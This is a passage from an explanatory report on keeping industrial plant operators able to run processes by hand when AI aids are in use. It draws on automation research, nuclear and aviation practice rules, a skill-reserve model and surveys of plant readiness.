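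The evidence on situation awareness conflicts, even among studies done outside real plants. The students with the AI aid scored lower on questions asked during the task, but Jamieson and Skraaning's disputed study of nuclear crews found higher awareness with more conventional automation. Neither experiment tested professionals with an AI aid.

Colonoscopy is a poor model of plant work in one important respect. A doctor using AI still steers the instrument and searches the bowel many times a month, while an operator whose AI adjusts the process may stop doing the task altogether. The operator's loss of skill could therefore be greater, and it would also be harder to detect. A clinic can compare hundreds of unaided examinations from before and after it introduces AI, but a plant has few manual takeovers, and no two are alike.

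The limited search also found no study that followed plant operators through months or years of work with AI and then tested them without it. Manzey and colleagues' participants used the aid for about two hours, and the reactor scenario in the formaldehyde plant study lasted 18 minutes.

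## What could keep operators able to run a plant without AI?

There are no long-term studies of operators who use AI, so the case for any remedy rests on reasoning, laboratory results and the experience of other industries. Some remedies are meant to make operators check the AI properly, while others give them practice without it. The second kind probably does more to limit skill loss.

### Checking the AI

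CISA and ASD's ACSC say that keeping a human in the loop maintains that person's training, but this depends on what the person does. Bainbridge objected that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out the answer and react more slowly than if they had planned the actions themselves. Approving a correct diagnosis takes almost none of the skill needed to make one. But in a study by Manzey and colleagues, students using a diagnostic aid opened nearly all the readings behind each diagnosis, and they diagnosed faults no worse once the aid was gone. This gives the agencies' claim some support, at least for oversight that involves real checking.

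A plant owner could give operators more practice during oversight by having them enter their own diagnosis before the aid shows its answer. Gan and Gan cite Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who reported that interfaces can reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In the earlier invented example of five recommendations a shift, an operator who did this for one of the five would make 200 unaided diagnoses a year. The plant would also have a record of how often the operator was right, which could reveal skill loss before a manual takeover did.

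Diagnosing first takes time, and speed was the main benefit of the AI aid in the simulated formaldehyde plant. Operators would not want to lose that speed in an emergency. Bainbridge also cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Diagnosing first therefore seems best suited to slow problems where a late answer does little harm.

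The agencies also want AI to explain its outputs, but they cite no test of whether explanations help operators catch mistakes. Bainbridge set a stricter condition, that if operators have to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even if other methods would work better. The influence diagram in the formaldehyde study comes fairly close to meeting this condition, since an engineer can trace how it links readings to faults. A neural network doesn't, and a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Operators also have to read even a good explanation and take it in, and some of Manzey and colleagues' students looked at the decisive readings without taking them in.

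Checking the AI against a separate sensor is a stronger safeguard because the operator doesn't have to follow the AI's reasoning. If the AI reports that a pump is healthy but a vibration sensor it doesn't use shows heavy shaking, one of them is wrong and the operator has a reason to investigate. Such checks can expose a fabricated reading, a drifting instrument or a model working outside the conditions it was trained on.

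Checking the AI against sensor readings can't expose an error that both share. If the AI and the operator's screen depend on the same faulty thermometer, they will agree. Sensors can't confirm a prediction that steam pressure will dip in 15 minutes, or show which response would be best. Operators can also misinterpret the information they have. In the Marshall pipeline spill, they had alarms almost at once but misjudged what the alarms meant. If the AI misses a fault, nothing prompts the operator to check.

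An attacker may also falsify the readings. *Psychophysiological Assessment of Acute Stress in Control Room Operators During Cyberattack Conditions* (Adeboboye, Amazu and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment to test whether students and staff notice false readings in a simulated plant, but it reports no results. Bainbridge passed on an older suggestion that would help here, to wire the displays of the main process values directly to the instruments and use software displays only for detail. Operators would then still have a familiar display if the computer went down.

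### Practising without it

To preserve manual skill, Bainbridge first suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If this idea is laughable, Bainbridge added, operators must be given simulator practice instead. Some operators may welcome the hands-on time. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

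Running the plant by hand for half an hour of an eight-hour shift would lose about 6% of whatever the AI saves. It should preserve the operator's sense of how far to move a valve and how long to wait, but it would give less practice in diagnosis. If five problems come up per shift, an operator would meet one during that half hour only about every third shift, or roughly 60 a year instead of 1,000. Diagnosis may well be the skill that fades faster, so hands-on control isn't enough by itself.

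The plant owner also has to decide what to switch off during practice. Operators can rehearse an AI failure by turning off the AI and leaving the ordinary control loops running. If they turn off the loops too, they rehearse losing the whole control system, which is much harder to handle and riskier to practise on a live plant.

Simulators can let operators practice on faults they don't get to handle in the plant, and not all simulators need to be expensive. According to Bainbridge, a very primitive one can teach the basic behavior of the process, and simple pictures of the control panel are enough for faults that operators can recognize from steady readings. Faults that operators recognize from changes over time require a simulator that shows those changes. Only training for fast, accurate reactions requires a simulator that closely copies the real plant.

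No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to teach general strategies for solving problems with the information available, rather than a set response to each known fault. A yearly drill that repeats the same pump failure would mostly teach operators to handle that failure. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so operators have to fill the gaps, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then count on them for intelligence.

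Simulators are also a sensible place to show operators wrong recommendations from the AI. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its next wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, which is a reason not to insert false recommendations into ordinary work. Using them in a simulator avoids most of that problem and can't damage the plant. How often operators would need to see them is unknown.

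### Rules that require practice

US nuclear regulators set a minimum amount of practice for licensed reactor operators. As Gan and Gan summarize the rules (10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59), an operator keeps active status only by performing the operator's functions for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of those functions under supervision before resuming the job. Each year, every licensed operator also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events, the latter on a simulator where necessary.

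The shift requirement comes to 56 or 60 hours a quarter, about a ninth of full-time work. It counts only time spent doing the job, so seven quiet shifts count as much as seven full of faults. The rule as summarized also doesn't distinguish between operators who diagnose problems themselves and those who accept an aid's diagnosis. The annual test and the practice of abnormal events partly make up for this. If a nuclear plant introduced an AI adviser, the test and practice would protect skill only if operators had to do them without it.

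Under a similar rule, airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in a type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days to fly it (14 CFR 121.439). The rule barely addresses how much of the rest of each flight they control by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flying in normal operations and training. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually and had no process for ensuring they stayed proficient at it.

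Recent practice seems to matter even for veterans. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), cited by Gan and Gan, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach. Recent flight practice predicted performance better than total flying experience. The study was observational, so it can't show that extra practice would have helped the weaker pilots. But it suggests that a plant owner shouldn't assume operators with 20 years' experience are ready to take over.

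### How much skill to keep in reserve

Gan and Gan's model starts from how well people need to perform when the automation fails, rather than from hours of practice. Its total evidence, *E*, is the sum of what people without special training would notice, what skilled people add, and what the automated checker adds. With false alarms fixed at 5%, the share of errors detected is Φ(√*E* − 1.645), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal curve below a value.

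| | Weaker checker | Best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available without special skill | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Human skill the organization retains | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Evidence from the checker | 2.25 | 16 |
| Errors detected while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Errors detected when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These are outputs of a model with chosen parameters, and nobody has observed them in a real organization. They still show why skill loses value when a good checker is working. If the organization with the weaker checker let its skill fall from 5.12 to 0.48, its detection rate under the formula would be about 53% instead of 86.8%, even with the checker working, and managers would notice quickly. If the organization with the best checker raised its skill from 0.48 to 5.12, its detection rate would rise only from 99.3% to about 99.9%. The extra skill would make a large difference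 only if the checker failed, raising detection from 21.5% to 75%.

Retraining people after a failure doesn't close this gap, because training takes time. Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1, loses 10% of its skill each period, and can't benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. If it starts at 1, its skill falls to 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the new training takes effect. To stay at or above 1, it has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If it lost 20% per period, it would have to start at about 1.95.

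If a period were three months, this would describe a plant where training an operator to run the process without the AI takes a year. The real rate of skill loss for plant operators is unknown, and running the process by hand would itself restore some skill, so the 37% margin isn't a staffing rule. But the calculation shows why a plant owner needs to know how fast skill fades and how long retraining takes, as well as how good the operators are today.

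Accepting more false alarms is an easier way to make up part of the shortfall. In the model, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases the best-checker organization's detection rate at the moment of failure from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra skill. In a plant, this might mean sending a field operator to look, or slowing production, on weaker evidence than usual. This works only if there are enough people to send and the process can safely slow down.

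Gan and Gan suggest that organizations could model their rules on the nuclear ones, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to detect, rather than on hours. This would answer the main objection to counting shifts, but someone would still have to decide which errors to include in the test.

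### How ready plants are now

Only 15% of survey respondents thought their sites were fully able to run by hand for more than two days. The figure comes from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a set of policy recommendations that the OT Cyber Coalition published on 17 November 2026. The IT Nerd (2026) reports it in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

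The figure comes from a survey of 696 people by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. According to Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, SANS asked whether critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

Zorz describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls. But Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals, and Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, calls them IT and security professionals, so some of the 40% may have been the wrong people to ask. Hinton also notes that seven vendors sponsored the survey, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

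The survey asked about losing the central control system, which plants depended on long before they had AI, so it doesn't show that AI caused the problem. A plant that lost only its AI would normally keep that system and its control loops, so the 15% figure probably understates how many plants could cope with an AI failure. The survey also doesn't establish a decline. In 2023, SANS found that 56% of organizations had a documented and exercised plan for running their engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident, but having a plan is much easier than running safely for two days.

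Only 29% of the survey respondents' organizations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. In a separate, smaller survey, security leaders said that 83% of their incident exercises require corporate IT security staff to attend, while 58% require plant managers and frontline operators. All the leaders who answered expected production to continue if corporate IT were compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Many of them are apparently relying on operators who may not be required to attend the exercises.

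SANS recommends yearly tests that include the operators who would run the plant by hand. An Estonian exercise in restoring the power system while its digital controls were disrupted led to similar advice. According to RIA's *‘In the worst case, we could be without electricity for days’*, the country needs people with the necessary know-how and clear roles, as well as technical solutions.

### The case for relying on automation

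Keeping everyone practised costs money and isn't always the safest choice. Automation that rarely fails may prevent more accidents than its operators' lost skill causes. Yokogawa and Honeywell have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell such systems, but Gan and Gan's model also supports it. In the model, the organization with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors over a long period that includes interruptions, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weaker checker. It misses more during the interruptions themselves (41.3% against 23.0%), but these are too rare to outweigh its advantage the rest of the time.

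That result assumes that errors are no more frequent when the checker is down. In a plant they may well be more frequent, because a power cut, a cyberattack or an unfamiliar operating condition can disable the AI and upset the process at the same time. The model's averages imply that about a fifth of errors occur during interruptions. If the share were above roughly 40%, and the two organizations kept the same levels of skill, the one with the weaker checker would miss fewer errors overall. An average is also of little use to a plant owner if a single missed fault could destroy the plant.

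Sometimes the automation should not hand control to the operator at all. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If none was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build the process. Practice does not help an operator who has no time to act. When operators have a few minutes, well-drilled manual responses can give them more time to work out what is wrong.

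Automatic shutdown reduces the need for manual takeover but doesn't remove it. A waterworks or a power grid can't stop for long without harming the people it serves. Operators also have to restart the process, and startup is one of the periods when they intervene most. If the AI is still unavailable then, they will need the same skills, although they will have more time to think and call for help.

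AI might also build skill in newcomers, who benefited most from the alarm guidance at Port Arthur. This is plausible, although Honeywell profits if plant owners believe it. A newcomer who sees the right response and the reason for it when an alarm occurs may learn faster than one who has to wait for a colleague to explain.

People can do better with an aid without learning from it, though. Gan and Gan cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on people learning a programming library, in which the effect of AI assistance on learning depended on how people used it. Newcomers may learn a good deal if they try to answer before comparing their answer with the AI's, but very little if they just copy it. Testing them on a simulated fault without the aid would show how much they have learned, but Honeywell has reported no such test.

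Recording what retiring experts know is valuable because they would otherwise take that knowledge with them. But a record of alarms and responses covers only past events, and Bainbridge's point about written procedures also applies to it. Chevron also relies on people to check each recommended response, and after the experts retire, someone will have to keep doing this as equipment and raw materials change.
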